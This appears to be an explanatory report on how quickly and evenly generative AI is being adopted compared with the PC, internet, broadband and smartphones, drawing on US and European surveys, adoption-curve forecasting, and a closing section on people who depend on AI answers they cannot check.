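In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared the adoption of generative AI, the personal computer and the internet by years since each reached the mass market. They dated the computer from August 1981, when IBM released its PC; the internet from April 1995, when the US government shut down its research network and left the traffic to commercial carriers; and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT. In August and November 2024 they surveyed about 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, with questions modelled on a 1984 Census Bureau survey about computers.

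Two years after generative AI launched, 39.6 percent of the Americans surveyed used it. About 20 percent of Americans used the internet at the same stage, and internet use took seven years to reach 60 percent. Later figures from the same researchers, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), put AI use at 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after launch. The comparison favours AI a little, because the early internet figures cover people of all ages and the AI figures leave out those over 64.

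The result also depends on the launch dates, which the economists chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would put the 1984 survey in year seven instead of year three.

The launch date matters less for use at work, because 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job in 1984 and 26.5 percent used generative AI in 2024. This part of the study therefore compares the two technologies at nearly the same stage, and it found education gaps of about the same size. In 1984, 20.2 percent of workers without a bachelor's degree used a computer at work, compared with 42.5 percent of those whose highest degree was a bachelor's. For AI, the rates were 18.1 and 36.2 percent. The log-odds gap was about 1 in both years.

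The age patterns for AI and computers were less alike. Among workers aged 50 to 64, 17.5 percent used AI, compared with 31.0 percent of those in their thirties. For computers, the rates were 19.4 and 29.5 percent, so older workers were further behind with AI.

Occupations that took up computers early have mostly taken up AI early too, but AI use is spread more evenly. In every group of occupations, between 15 and 50 percent of workers used AI, while computer use in 1984 was above 50 percent in three groups and below 10 percent in two. Those early differences in computer use lasted for decades. The main difference in who adopted the two technologies is gender. In 1984, when many working women were secretaries, women were more likely than men to use computers at work, but men are more likely to use AI.

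The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, raised the estimate of AI use in late 2024 to 45 percent. The earlier version described AI adoption at work as equally fast as the computer's, and the patterns of use for the two technologies as very similar. The new abstract describes AI adoption at work as faster and omits the claim that the patterns are very similar.

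### The internet in 2000 and chatbots in 2026

In 2000, 52 percent of American adults used the internet, and in February 2026, 49 percent used chatbots. Pew Research Center found that internet use in 2000 was 70 percent among people under 30, 61 percent at ages 30 to 49, 46 percent at 50 to 64, and 14 percent at 65 and over. It found that chatbot use in the same four groups is 66, 61, 42 and 23 percent. The age pattern is almost the same up to 64, and chatbot use is higher than internet use was only among people 65 and over.

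The two years are even closer than the totals show, because the population has aged. People aged 65 and over are now almost a quarter of American adults. With today's mix of ages, about 48 percent of the 2000 population would have been online.

The 2026 rates by gender and income in this table come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). In each pair of rates, the group that led in 2000 comes first.

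| Groups compared | Internet, 2000 | Chatbots, 2026 | Point gap, then and now | Log-odds gap, then and now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 and 65 or over | 70% and 14% | 66% and 23% | 56 and 43 | 2.7 and 1.9 |
| Under 30 and 50 to 64 | 70% and 46% | 66% and 42% | 24 and 24 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Highest and lowest income group | 81% and 34% | 66% and 41% | 47 and 25 | 2.1 and 1.0 |
| White and Black adults | 53% and 38% | 46% and 49% | 15 and −3 | 0.6 and −0.1 |
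| Men and women | 54% and 50% | 50% and 47% | 4 and 3 | 0.2 and 0.1 |

The improvement among older adults may be smaller than it looks. The 2000 survey was by telephone, while 4,930 of the 5,119 people in the 2026 chatbot survey answered online. When the internet series moved from telephone to web and mail in 2023, the rate among people aged 65 and over jumped to 88 percent, about eight points above its earlier trend. If telephone polls understated older people's internet use by the same amount in 2000, measured in log-odds, the true rate then would have been about 23 percent instead of 14, the same as their rate of chatbot use now.

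The error was probably smaller in 2000, when far more people answered telephone polls, so part of the improvement is likely real. If the newer surveys are wrong instead, the 23 percent for chatbots could be too high, because Pew Research Center weights its panel to match how often people go online in those surveys.

The income groups in the two surveys are more comparable than their labels suggest. In the 2000 survey, the bottom group was households under $30,000 and the top group was those with $75,000 or more, which would be about $56,000 and $140,000 in 2025 prices. In the 2026 survey, the cutoffs are $51,900 and $155,600 for a household of three. But the 2026 survey adjusts incomes for household size and local prices, which the 2000 survey did not. Many pensioners live alone on small incomes. The 2000 brackets counted them among the poorest, while the newer method counts some of them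 as middle-income. The 2000 income gap therefore reflects age differences more than the 2026 gap does, and this accounts for some of the apparent halving of the income gap.

The gap between white and Black adults has disappeared, since Black adults' three-point lead in AI use is within the margin of error. AI is not the only reason, because Black Americans were already ahead of white Americans in smartphone ownership in 2011 and were only four points behind in internet use by 2026.

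In 2000, the widest gap in internet use was by education, with 59 percentage points between college graduates and people who had not finished high school. The 2026 report breaks down chatbot use by age, race, gender, income and party, but not by education.

"Using a chatbot" is also vaguer than "using the internet", so a survey's wording can change the stage that AI appears to have reached. The Census Bureau found that 57 percent of Americans had used AI tools by June 2025, according to beSpacific's *How many Americans are using AI and how?*. That is eight points higher than the share who used chatbots eight months later, probably because the Census question covered more kinds of tools. Other surveys agree more closely. The chatbot figures imply that about 56 percent of adults under 65 used chatbots in early 2026, and Bick and colleagues found 57.9 percent for generative AI in the same quarter.

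Choosing a later year for the internet would make little difference. In 2003, when 61 percent of adults were online, the log-odds gap between the youngest and oldest was 2.5, still well above the 1.9 for chatbots.

### Education in sixteen European countries

Watanabe made the same-stage comparison for education, using Eurostat's surveys of people aged 16 to 74. The internet and AI figures both count people who used the technology in the previous three months, and group people by the highest level of schooling they completed. High education means a degree or another qualification beyond secondary school, and low education means lower secondary school at most.

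The method matches the share of a country's people who used generative AI in 2025 to the year when the share using the internet was closest, provided the two rates are within five percentage points. It then subtracts the internet's education gap in that year from the AI education gap in 2025. In Spain, for example, 37.9 percent of people used generative AI in 2025, and the closest internet rate was 36.6 percent, in 2003. The table gives the rates among people with low and high education in four of the countries, with the ratio gap in brackets.

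| Country | Internet, matched year | Generative AI, 2025 | Point gap, internet | Point gap, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 14.9% and 71.2% (2003) | 20.2% and 50.6% | 56.3 (ratio 4.8) | 30.4 (ratio 2.5) |
| Greece | 16.1% and 75.9% (2010) | 18.9% and 66.4% | 59.8 (ratio 4.7) | 47.5 (ratio 3.5) |
| Latvia | 19.2% and 63.8% (2004) | 42.4% and 46.9% | 44.6 (ratio 3.3) | 4.5 (ratio 1.1) |
| Malta | 28.4% and 91.6% (2007) | 14.9% and 71.5% | 63.2 (ratio 3.2) | 56.6 (ratio 4.8) |

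Sixteen of the 35 countries had a match. In those 16, the median education gap was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet, and the median ratio was 2.8 for AI and 3.9 for the internet. The AI gap was smaller in percentage points in every country except North Macedonia, where the two were almost equal. The AI ratio was smaller in 13 countries, all except Malta, Portugal and North Macedonia. In log-odds, the AI gap was smaller in 15 of the 16.

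Latvia's gap is tiny partly because the "low" education category includes teenagers who are still at school. In Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Czechia, people with low education use AI more than the average person. Students were far ahead with the internet too, and about 86 percent of them used it in the matched year, the same share that uses AI now. But in the 2000s the low-education group also included many older people who had left school early. Most of them have since died or passed the survey's age limit of 74, so students probably make up more of the group today.

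To exclude most students, Watanabe repeated the comparison for people aged 25 to 54. The AI gap was smaller than the internet gap in all 12 countries that could be matched, by a median of 21.7 points. Students therefore explain some, but not most, of the difference between AI and the internet.

The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction, because Europeans have more education now than when the internet was spreading, and the same overall rate of use can hide different rates within each education group. When the internet figures are recalculated using each country's current mix of education and the years are matched again, the AI gap is smaller than the internet gap by a median of 11.5 points instead of 27.6. When countries are matched on the rate among people with medium education, the AI gap is smaller by 10.0 points.

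These checks cover only seven and eight countries, and part of the drop comes from which countries they include. Six of the seven countries in the first check were also in the main comparison, where their median change was about 16 points, not 27.6. So allowing for the education mix may have cut the estimate by about a third, not by more than half as it first appears. With so few countries, the true figure could be almost anywhere from 2 to 42 points.

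The ratio is less dependable than the point gap. AI's ratio was smaller in 13 countries and larger in 3. If either result were equally likely in each country, a split at least that uneven would come up about 2% of the time. Leaving out five countries whose matched year was the first in their internet record makes the split 9 to 2. AI's ratio is still smaller in about four fifths of countries, but a split that uneven would come up by chance more than 6% of the time. Tightening the matching rule from five points to 2.5 weakens the result more, reducing the split to 7 to 3. The ratio is also unstable where very few people with low education were online, as in Romania.

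The most serious weakness is that the comparison leaves out the countries that went online first. Eurostat's internet record begins in 2002, when more people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands already used the internet than use generative AI now. These countries had passed the matching stage before the surveys started. Twelve EU members dropped out for this reason, including France, Italy and Poland. The 16 remaining countries are mostly in southern and eastern Europe, and the data don't show how the gap in the north would compare.

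The American data supply only part of the missing evidence. The United States also went online early, and the education gap in AI use at work there was no smaller than it had been for computers. But that comparison is with computers rather than the internet and covers only people with jobs, so it doesn't contradict the European result.

Watanabe had seen some of the figures before writing the analysis plan and expected AI's gap to be smaller, which is a reason to put less weight on the significance tests. However, the data and code are public, so anyone can rerun the analysis. The most reliable finding is that the median fall in the point gap stayed well above zero in every version of the comparison with eight or more countries.

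### Online banking as a check

AI's gap may be smaller than the internet's for reasons unrelated to AI. Europeans in 2025 had more schooling and more computer experience than Europeans in 2004, so perhaps any technology that arrived after the internet would have spread more equally. To test this, Watanabe found the year when each country's rate of online banking was closest to its 2025 rate of AI use, then compared banking's education gap in that year with the internet's.

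Banking spread no more equally than the internet did. Measured as a ratio, the gap in banking was larger than the internet's in 12 of 15 countries, typically by about 40 percent. Measured in percentage points, it was smaller in eight countries and larger in seven, so there was no clear difference.

Rising education may explain some of online banking's larger ratio, since a larger leading group raises the ratio at any given overall rate. Banking reached each rate later than the internet did, when more people had degrees. The same change should have raised the ratio for AI too, yet AI's ratio was smaller than the internet's in most countries. This result is therefore hard to explain as what usually happens with later technologies, although one comparison can't rule that out. Online banking also requires more of its users than a chatbot does, because they need an account and have to trust the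 system with their money.

### Why AI might start out more equal

In 2000, going online usually meant buying a computer and modem and paying for a connection. Most people who try a chatbot today already own a phone or computer that can run it, and the basic versions are free. Bick and colleagues found that 34 percent of people used generative AI outside work two years after launch, while only 5 percent used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC came out. AI and computers spread about equally fast at work, where employers paid for the computers. This fits the idea that low cost mattered most at home, and it might explain why the education gap in AI use at work is no narrower than it was for computers.

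The cost of equipment doesn't explain the whole gap. Blank and colleagues studied only households with a home computer, and the richer ones were still more likely to use ChatGPT.

Equipment explains even less of the age gap. Among Americans who are online, about a quarter of those aged 65 and over use chatbots, compared with two thirds of those under 30. Most of the older non-users could start without buying anything, whereas in 2000 most older people would have had to buy something before they could use the internet.

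People can also type or speak to a chatbot in ordinary language, without training. OODA Loop's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* lists this, along with the use of existing devices, among the reasons AI has spread so fast, and it should help people who find menus and technical terms difficult. But *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian study, found that the strongest positive predictor of using generative AI was experience with other language technologies. Each step up the study's experience scale multiplied the odds of using AI by 1.86, while graduate education and higher income each multiplied them by about 1.7. Experience may not be the cause, since people who like trying new tools will have tried the earlier ones too.

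The Italian study also found a gender gap that the American figures barely show. Women's odds of using generative AI were 60 percent lower than men's. Women were less likely than men to use it by 5.0 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34, and by 17.3 points among those aged 65 and over. An easy interface had not made use equal in Italy.

Some people have not heard of chatbots, so free access doesn't help them. In the 2026 American survey, 20 percent of people with lower incomes had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 4 percent of those with upper incomes. If none of that 20 percent use chatbots, they make up about a third of lower-income non-users. That part of the gap could close easily as more people hear about chatbots.

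### What counting users leaves out

The comparison is less encouraging if it counts only daily users instead of everyone who ever uses a chatbot. According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 24 percent of American adults use chatbots daily. From the youngest age group to the oldest, the rates are 31, 34, 19 and 7 percent. In March 2004, when 25 percent of adults had broadband at home, the broadband rates by age were 33, 31, 23 and 7 percent.

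Broadband and AI chatbots were both adopted first by people who were already online, although having a broadband line differs from using a chatbot every day. By this comparison, the age gap in AI use is about as wide as broadband's was at the same stage. Whether the gaps in AI use are smaller therefore depends on which earlier technology AI is compared with and how strictly we define a user.

A survey that asked only whether people used AI would also hide most of the pay gap between users, because it would group occasional users with daily users. Bick and colleagues compared workers of similar age, education, occupation and industry in 2024. Those who used AI every workday earned 40 percent more than those who did not use it, and those who used it on some days earned 22 percent more. People who used AI at work, but not in the previous week, earned no more than non-users. These differences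 don't show that AI raised anyone's pay, since better-paid people may have more tasks it can help with or may try new tools sooner.

Men and women in the American survey use chatbots at nearly equal rates, 50 percent and 47 percent. But 22 percent of men say they are extremely or very confident in using them, compared with 15 percent of women, and men are also more likely to have heard a lot about them.

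AI use also varies widely within a single occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". People in many occupations use generative AI for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Comparisons by education or occupation miss this variation.

The gaps between countries are also larger when measured by hours of use than by the share of workers who use AI. The St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, reported that 36.3 percent of workers in Britain and 25.6 percent in Italy used AI in early 2026. The American share was 18 percent higher than Britain's and 68 percent higher than Italy's. But American workers used AI for 5.2 percent of all their working hours, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple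 the share in Germany, France and Italy.

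## How well can past adoption curves forecast who will use AI?

Past adoption curves are a good guide to which groups will take up AI assistants first, but they poorly predict how fast the other groups will follow, how many people will never start, and how much each group will use the technology. For example, estimates of when half of Americans aged 65 and over will use chatbots range from 2028 to 2034, depending on the method.

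### How to make a forecast

A forecaster chooses one or more older technologies that resemble the new one and fits a curve to each, then chooses a ceiling, the share of people who will ever adopt the new technology. The curve gives an adoption path for the whole population, and shifting it by each group's lag gives a path for that group.

The curve can be logistic, but forecasters of new products often use the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people adopt because of advertising or news, and others because they see people around them adopting:

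new adopters this year = (a + b × Y/m) × (m − Y)

Here Y is the share of people who have already adopted, m is the ceiling, a is the strength of innovation and b is the strength of imitation. Suppose m is 80 percent, a is 0.02 and b is 0.4. In the first year there is nobody to imitate, and 1.6 percent of people adopt (0.02 × 80). In the second year another 2.2 percent do. When 40 percent have adopted, adoption rises by 8.8 points a year, 8 of them from imitation. If a were zero, the curve would be logistic.

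Before a product goes on sale there are no sales data to fit, so forecasters take the Bass parameters a and b from older products. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested this on American consumer electronics. They fitted Bass curves to 23 products launched before 1995, such as camcorders and cordless telephones, and used them to forecast sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras and smartphones. Every method they tried tended to produce large errors. Averaging several older products worked better than relying on the most similar one, but using more than five or six added little.

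Adoption should be easier to forecast than sales, which include replacements and second purchases. But the researchers also dropped any older product whose sales gave implausible values in the Bass model, reasoning that a manager would do the same. A forecaster who does this will never predict a decline like the one between 1920 and 1940, when the number of telephones on American farms fell by a million.

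According to Goodwin and colleagues, most researchers advise taking only a and b from an older product and estimating the ceiling, m, in some other way, such as from surveys of buying intentions, population figures or managers' judgement. Older technologies suggest a wide range of possible ceilings for AI. Among American adults, internet use has reached 97 percent, smartphone ownership 91 percent and home broadband 78 percent.

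### Why the ceiling stays unknown for so long

Chatbot use among Americans aged 65 and over rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Each row below describes a logistic curve that passes exactly through both figures.

| Assumed ceiling | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% | 40% |
| 60% | 12% | 23% | 36% | 48% | 58% |
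| 80% | 12% | 23% | 38% | 54% | 73% |
| 100% | 12% | 23% | 40% | 59% | 87% |

Two surveys are not enough to distinguish these curves. A third in 2028 would probably rule out the one with the lowest ceiling, but the other three curves would still be within four points of each other, which is about the margin of error for one age group. By 2034 those three are almost 30 points apart.

More data from the early years would add little information about the ceiling on adoption. In a logistic curve, yearly growth is proportional to Y × (1 − Y/m), where Y is the share of people who have adopted and m is the ceiling. When Y is 2 percent, the bracket is 0.95 if the ceiling is 40 percent and 0.98 if it is 100 percent, a difference too small for any survey to detect. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general problem with S-curves. Early data contain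 a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling or the midpoint, and the reverse is true after the midpoint.

They also show that even perfect early data may not reveal the ceiling on adoption. The logistic formula assumes that growth slows in proportion to the share of eventual adopters who have already joined, but real growth may not start to slow until half of them have. They draw four curves of this second kind, with ceilings that differ by up to a factor of ten. The curves are identical until each nears its own ceiling.

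Early users may also differ from later ones. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, describe a new drug that had two separate markets. Severely ill patients, who had been waiting for it, took it up early, and patients with mild symptoms came later. A curve fitted to the first group could not have been used to predict how many of the second would follow. If programmers and students are the equivalent of the severely ill patients for AI, how quickly they took it up may be a poor guide to whether retired people will.

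When forecasters use a computer to estimate the ceiling, the total number of people who will eventually adopt a technology, the estimate is usually too low. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), Van Den Bulte and Lilien found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. In twelve real cases, the estimated ceiling rose about 5 percent with each 10 percent rise in recorded adoption. Their simulations showed that the estimate could be 20 percent too low even when the Bass model was correct. Making the model more flexible did not help, and in six cases it made the estimates drift more.

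Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, also warn that fitted logistic curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the data allow. They suggest trying several fits and favouring the one with the highest ceiling, if there is a good reason to. They also mention a study that ran 35,000 fits on simulated data to estimate how uncertain the ceiling is at each stage of the curve. Some researchers trust no estimate made before the curve's midpoint, and chatbot use among American adults has only just reached 49 percent.

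Forecast errors can be very large. A July 2020 forecast put total COVID-19 infections worldwide at about 14 million, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. For decades, forecasters have also predicted that world oil production was about to peak.

### When will half of older Americans use chatbots?

Fixing the ceiling at 100 percent avoids the bias towards low ceilings but can make adoption look too fast. Chatbot use among people aged 65 and over rose from about 12 percent to about 23 percent in two years. In log-odds, that is a rise from −1.99 to −1.21, or 0.39 a year. If that pace continued, use would reach 50 percent, a log-odds of zero, in early 2029.

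A forecast based on the lags between age groups gives the same date. In 2026, adoption among people aged 65 and over was about the same as it had been among people aged 50 to 64 in 2024. Adoption among people aged 50 to 64 had likewise reached about the 2024 level of people aged 30 to 49. If each group stays two years behind the next younger one, the oldest will reach 42 percent in 2028 and 61 percent in 2030. The agreement adds little confidence because both methods use the same two surveys.

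The adoption curves of older technologies give later dates. The table starts each curve in the year when about 23 percent of people aged 65 and over used the technology.

| Assumed path for people aged 65 and over | Years from 23% to 50% | Half use chatbots in | Rate in early 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots since 2024 | 3 | 2029 | 40% |
| Smartphone, 2014 to 2018 | 4 | 2030 | 35% |
| Internet, 2003 to 2011 | 8 | 2034 | 30% |
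| Home broadband, 2008 to 2016 | 8 | 2034 | 29% |

The internet row uses rates from Pew Research Center's telephone polls, which found 22 percent in 2003, 46 percent in 2011 and 54 percent in 2012. If those polls missed as many older internet users then as they seem to have missed by 2021, the group really took six or seven years to go from 23 to 50 percent, and the forecast date moves up to 2032 or 2033.

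The 2029 date is also uncertain. If the two chatbot figures are off by two points in opposite directions, the date could be as early as 2028 or as late as 2031. Pew also changed its question between the two surveys. If two of the 12 points in 2024 came from people who had tried a chatbot and stopped, current use has grown faster than the figures suggest, and half of older people would be using chatbots by the middle of 2028.

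One way to choose between the methods is to test how well two years of data would have predicted the adoption of earlier technologies. The table shows the results for people aged 65 and over, with each forecast based on two surveys taken two years apart and an assumed adoption ceiling of 100 percent.

| Technology | Rates in the two surveys | Predicted year for 50% | Actual year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
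| Internet | 14% (2001), 22% (2003) | 2007 | 2011 | 4 years too early |
| Home broadband | 14% (2006), about 25% (2008) | 2011 | 2016 | 5 years too early |
| Smartphone | 11% (2011), 18% (2013) | 2018 | 2018 | none |

The method was right once and much too early twice. The early figures would not have shown which forecasts would be wrong, since internet use and smartphone ownership were growing at almost the same rate, 0.27 and 0.29 a year in log-odds. Three cases are too few to correct the chatbot forecast, but they suggest that 2029 is close to the earliest likely date. A range of 2029 to 2034 reflects the uncertainty better than either year alone.

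The next surveys should narrow the range of forecasts. If chatbots kept spreading at their current pace, 31 percent of older people would use them in early 2027, compared with about 26 percent if they followed the internet's path. Those figures are too close for a survey to distinguish reliably. By 2028 the forecasts would be 40 and 30 percent, and a survey of a thousand older people could distinguish them if it kept the 2026 wording. The smartphone's path, which gives 35 percent in 2028, would be harder to rule out.

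It would also help to know why older people are not using chatbots. In 2026, 70 percent of them had heard at least a little about chatbots, and about a third of those used them, compared with 47 percent of people aged 50 to 64 who had heard of them. If every older person heard of chatbots and the same share used them, use would reach only 33 percent, so publicity alone will not bring it to 50 percent. Many who already know about chatbots would have to change their minds.

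Today's 60-year-olds turning 65 would not be enough either. If people now aged 57 to 64 make up two fifths of those 65 and over in 2034 and nobody changes their habits, about a third of that group would use chatbots.

### What earlier forecasters got right

The US Commerce Department's *Falling Through the Net* reports, published between 1995 and 2000, popularised the idea of a digital divide. The 1999 report warned that gaps in internet access by income, education and race were widening. It was right, but the widening soon stopped. In Pew's surveys, the gap in internet use between the poorest and richest households peaked at 48 percentage points in 2001 and had fallen to 35 by 2007. The gap between white and Black adults fell from 17 points in 2001 to 10 in 2009 and 4 in 2026.

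The department's next report, *A Nation Online*, came out in 2002 under a new administration and was much more optimistic. It stressed that internet use among the poorest families was growing by 25 percent a year. If that growth had continued, by the end of 2006 they would have matched the richest families' 2001 rate of 79 percent. But in 2006 only 52 percent of adults with household incomes under $30,000 were online, and that group included people well above the report's poorest bracket, which ended at $15,000.

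Steven Martin, the sociologist who criticised *A Nation Online*, was closer but still too optimistic. He estimated that 90 percent of the poorest might not be online until 2013, which is almost exactly what a logistic curve through the government's two surveys gives. In 2013, 72 percent of adults with household incomes under $30,000 were online, and the group did not pass 90 percent until 2024. His forecast, which many would have called pessimistic, was about a decade too early, and he used the same method that gives 2029 for chatbots.

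Pippa Norris's 2001 book set out two possible paths for adoption, and each has since fitted a different technology. American internet use followed the normalisation model, in which late groups end up close to early ones, while home broadband looks more like stratification, in which gaps persist. People who said that falling prices would end the divide were right about internet use and smartphones, but those who said it would harden were right about home broadband and, so far, about the gap between rich and poor countries.

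Van Dijk and Hacker were mostly right that gaps in possession would close, but nobody can yet check their forecast that gaps in skill would grow. The Dutch team that disagreed with them made a reasonable forecast of access.

A forecast of AI use has already needed a large correction. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues estimated that Claude use per person would be equal across US states in two to five years if the recent trend continued. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) used newer data to raise the estimate to five to nine years. The states were still becoming more alike, but more slowly than before. The top five states' share of use per person fell from 30 to 24 percent between August 2025 and February 2026. Use became less equal across countries over the same period. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of the total in February, up from 45 percent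 in the previous report.

Those figures cover one company's users, a small and unusual group. The revision is still a useful warning, because the forecasters had good data and just a few more months of it roughly doubled their forecast.

### What could make AI different

All of these forecasts assume that people decide to adopt AI roughly as they decided to adopt telephones or smartphones. There are several reasons to doubt this.

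People may get AI without choosing it. Counting readers of AI search summaries as users would already put Americans aged 65 and over at 38 percent or more, much closer to half. When AI comes inside something people buy for another reason, the usual order of age groups can change. Pew Research Center asked about household devices that use AI:

| Have a device that uses AI | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
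|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 33% | 41% | 36% | 24% |
| Smart doorbell | 18% | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| Robot vacuum | 9% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| Smart thermostat | 7% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

Older people are about as likely as people under 30 to have a robot vacuum or a smart thermostat with AI. This is probably because few young adults own a home, which is also why older Americans were more likely than younger ones to have a telephone by the 1990s.

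The product is also changing while it spreads. Appel and colleagues compared Claude conversations over eight months in 2025 and found that people began using it for new things soon after new features arrived. The share of conversations that involved searching databases and other electronic sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 percent after Claude gained web search. The share for writing new code rose from 4.1 to 8.6 percent, while the share for fixing existing code fell from 16.1 to 13.3 percent. An assistant that can do more may attract people who saw no use for the older version, which would raise the ceiling on adoption. A newer product may also replace it. Petropoulos and colleagues describe how the stomach drug cimetidine spread quickly after its launch in 1976, until a better-tolerated rival appeared in 1981 and overtook it. Chatbot use could similarly fall if people moved to AI agents or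 to AI built into other software, and a survey that asked only about chatbots would record a decline.

One version of the Bass model multiplies the growth rate by a term for prices, advertising or policy, and another lets the ceiling on adoption rise as knowledge of the product spreads. Both are useful for explaining past adoption, but forecasting with them requires knowing future prices and products.

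Prices could rise, or companies could tighten the limits on free use. People could cancel subscriptions, as farm families gave up telephones that cost more than they were worth. There is little direct evidence of how households would react. Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude through its programming interface were not very sensitive to price, but a business that earns money from a task can afford more than a pensioner asking about a prescription. Among people who pay for Claude, 55 percent of computing tasks go to the most powerful type of model, compared with 45 percent of educational tasks. Anthropic suggests that students may be saving their usage allowance, but a cheaper model may also be good enough for homework. Higher handset prices would matter more in poorer countries, where many people have no other way to get online.

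Some people may refuse AI because they distrust it. In earlier waves, young people used new technology the most and were the most enthusiastic about it. People under 30 are also the most likely to use chatbots, but they are the most pessimistic about AI. In Pew's survey, 37 percent of them expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, compared with 28 percent of people aged 65 and over. One in five said chatbots hurt their creativity, and one in four said they help it. In every age group, between 61 and 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly.

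Two thirds of young people use chatbots so far, despite their pessimism. Their use has grown more slowly than that of other groups, at 0.23 a year in log-odds compared with about 0.4 in each of the three older groups. If young people's adoption curve is as steep as the others' but levels off at a lower share, its ceiling would be about 79 percent, close to home broadband's. That estimate comes from two surveys with different questions, and early data tend to make ceilings look too low. It would be worth taking seriously if the next survey also showed slow growth among people under 30.

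AI assistants require an internet connection, which many people still lack. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI. ITU counted only 2.2 billion people as offline that year, so Microsoft's figure presumably includes people who are online but have few digital skills. The report also found that the gap in AI use between countries widens sharply where national income is below $20,000 a person, and that use is below 10 percent in some of the poorest countries.

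ITU's 2025 report put the share of people online in low-income countries at 23 percent, and its 2026 report put it at 32 percent, an increase probably due in large part to revised estimates. At most about a third of people there could therefore use an AI assistant directly, however good or cheap it became. That limit will rise as the internet spreads, so forecasting AI use there also requires forecasting internet use, which adds its own errors. An adoption curve based on Americans, nearly all of whom were online before ChatGPT existed, would be badly wrong for a low-income country.

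### Which parts of the forecast to trust

Past technologies are most reliable for predicting which groups will use AI more. In the United States, each older age group was less likely than the one below it to use the internet in 2000, subscribe to broadband in 2004, own a smartphone in 2011 and use chatbots in 2026. A forecast made when ChatGPT came out, based only on the internet's record, would have ranked all four age groups correctly. Higher-income and better-educated people also came first each time. A Danish study that Blank and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT was more common among younger and less experienced workers, and less common among women and lower earners.

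Past rankings of which groups adopt technology first are less reliable for gender and race, where early leads in computer and internet use have reversed or disappeared with AI. National income is a good guide to which countries will use AI most, but it would not have predicted that the United Arab Emirates would rank first.

Technologies have spread at very different speeds. The telephone took more than twice as long as the smartphone to go from half of people to nine in ten. AI could spread faster than both and still leave a wide gap, because the size of the gap depends on the speed of adoption multiplied by the time one group lags behind another. The lag between age groups has been about two years for chatbots. People aged 65 and over took 11 years to reach the rate of internet use that people aged 50 to 64 had in 2000.

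Adoption curves are least useful for forecasting how much people will use AI, because they show how many people have adopted a technology but not how much time they spend using it. In the browsing records that Blank and colleagues studied, the third of households whose earlier browsing suggested they had the most use for a chatbot were 1.7 times as likely to have tried ChatGPT by late 2024 as the third with the least. The top third also spent 2.2 times as large a share of their browsing time on it, 0.59 percent compared with 0.27 percent.

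Early users may also keep an advantage after others start using the technology. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was three points when comparing only similar tasks, and four after also allowing for country, model and type of use. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The data also left out people who had tried Claude and given up, which would make experienced users look better. If practice explains some of the difference, someone who starts in 2034 will have eight years less of it than someone who started in 2026, though both will count the same in an adoption rate.

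## Who is likely to depend on AI systems they cannot check?

The people most likely to depend on AI they cannot check are not always the last to adopt it. The best evidence concerns older and disabled people whose calls to a public agency now often go to a chatbot. For most other groups, researchers have measured how much people use AI or how well they judge its answers, but seldom both. They have rarely measured whether these people could get help elsewhere.

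Dependence means relying on a system for something important with no workable alternative. Scrutiny means being able to check a system's answers against something else, learn who shaped it and how, and contest or refuse its results. Late adoption, dependence and lack of scrutiny are different problems, and a person can have any one without the other two.

About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over do not use chatbots. Those who still have a doctor, a bank branch and officials who answer the phone are late adopters, but they do not depend on AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a detail in an obscure film may be unable to check the answer, but a wrong one does them little harm. John McGing could not avoid a chatbot when he called the US Social Security Administration for his son, according to KFF Health News. He wanted to know how to prevent overpayments that the government might later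 reclaim, but the chatbot repeated stock answers, and pressing keys did nothing. McGing used to work for the agency, so he could tell that the answers were useless, but he reached a person only when the bot malfunctioned.

Three tests help to find the groups at risk:

- **Reliance:** How much of something important do these people do through AI, whether or not they chose to?
- **Checking:** Can they compare an answer with another source and tell when it is wrong?
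- **Alternative:** If they refuse the AI, can they get the same help another way, at a cost in time and money they can bear?

### Do people notice a wrong answer?

Many people accept a wrong answer from AI even when they are free to say they don't know. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details rarely appear in online text, and the AI model got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. In the fourth experiment, with 843 people, some could ask the AI for advice and some could not. Some people in each group won money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones.

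| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
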